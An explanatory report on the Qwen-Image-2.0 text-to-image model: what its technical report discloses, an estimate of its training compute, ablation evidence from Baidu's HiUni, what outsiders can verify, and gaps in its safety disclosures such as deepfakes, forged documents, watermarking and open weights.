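| Prompt enhancer | The text rules and the weight of each reward |
| Transformer | Layers, width, parameter count and patch size |
| Data | The pictures, their sources and number, and the filter thresholds |
| Main training | Code, type and number of chips, training time, steps at each resolution |
| Preference tuning | The reward models, their weights and the exact loss |
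| Distillation | The training prompts and the use of guidance |

Computing power may be a smaller obstacle than data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If Qwen-Image-2.0 has 7 billion parameters and uses one token for every 32 by 32 pixels, the published steps, batch sizes and resolutions imply between $1 \times 10^{23}$ and $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations for the image tokens in the first two training phases. A thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second would finish in three to nine days. Captions, source pictures for editing and failed experiments would add to this, perhaps several times over. Many companies could still afford it, but few have billions of well-captioned pictures and tens of thousands of human judgments.

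Ablations are the scarcest evidence in the report. In an ablation, developers change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. Without ablations, readers can see that the new model is better than the old one but not which of the many changes made it better. Ablations don't have to be run at full scale. For *HiUni*, the Baidu team trained three small versions of its model that differed only in a shortcut that carries fine detail to the output. The version with raw pixels in the shortcut scored 0.314 on an image-generation test, compared with 0.284 for the one with processed features and 0.267 for the one without a shortcut.

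The Baidu team also reports that its early training runs often became unstable when every layer of the image-generating part used standard modulation, and that later runs went more smoothly after the team removed it from those layers. This lends some support to the Qwen team's view that simpler modulation makes training more stable. The support is indirect because Baidu's model generates pixels without a compressor and the Qwen team removed only the modulation's added term.

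Few developers make full reproduction possible. Baidu publishes its layer sizes and a complete training schedule, but it too trained mostly on private data. Releasing the weights of Qwen-Image-2.0 would let others verify the model's scores and look inside it for explanations, but they still couldn't reproduce it.

Outsiders can check some claims without the weights or data. Anyone with access to Alibaba's service can run Qwen-Image-2.0 on LongText, a public test of long text in pictures. In Baidu's table, the first Qwen-Image scored 0.946 on it in Chinese and 0.943 in English, so a score for Qwen-Image-2.0 would show how much long text has improved. However, outsiders can't repeat such tests once Alibaba withdraws the version they used.

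### Safety disclosures

The May report says very little about safety. The first data stage includes a filter for explicit images, but the report has no section on misuse, pictures of real people or watermarks. Filtering gives the model fewer explicit examples to learn from, but the finished model may still be able to draw such images, and the team reports no test of this.

The team worked to make pictures of real people accurate, so these pictures deserve more attention than they get. In June, it rewarded the model for keeping faces recognisable after an edit, and it rejected one way of tuning partly because the model became worse at drawing celebrities. Qwen-Image-2.1 can also preserve a person's identity from reference pictures, which is equally useful for editing one's own holiday photographs and for putting a colleague or a politician in a scene that never happened.

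Accurate text creates a similar problem with documents. Garbled letters used to reveal many fake tickets and screenshots, but they are becoming a less reliable clue. For Zhidongxi, Cheng had Qwen-Image-3.0 design a ticket for a concert by the singer Eason Chan, with the right theme, date and address, and reproduce the home screen of an office app. One of Qwen's own demonstrations shows a coffee poster inside a WeChat conversation.

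Labels can help if they stay on the picture. Alibaba Cloud's service can add a visible watermark in the corner, but the customer decides whether to turn it on. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require online services to label AI-generated images, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Someone who runs 2.1 on their own computer can leave out any label or content filter. The research licence forbids commercial use but can't physically prevent it, and Alibaba can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

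The best safety argument for keeping weights closed is that a company that runs the model itself can refuse requests, block abusive customers and correct its filters later. The argument is weaker for Qwen-Image-2.0 because the open version 2.1 already offers similar abilities to anyone with a good graphics card. Open weights also have a safety benefit, because researchers can test a downloaded model for bias or explicit output as often as they like, without relying on a service that might block their requests or change the model during testing.

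ImgEdit, GEdit and the reasoning test by Yang and colleagues measure how well a model carries out an edit, so they don't show how often it refuses a harmful one. A direct test would send the same harmful requests to Alibaba's service and to a local copy of 2.1. If the service refused requests that the local copy carried out, most of the protection would come from Alibaba's filters, which wouldn't apply to downloaded weights.
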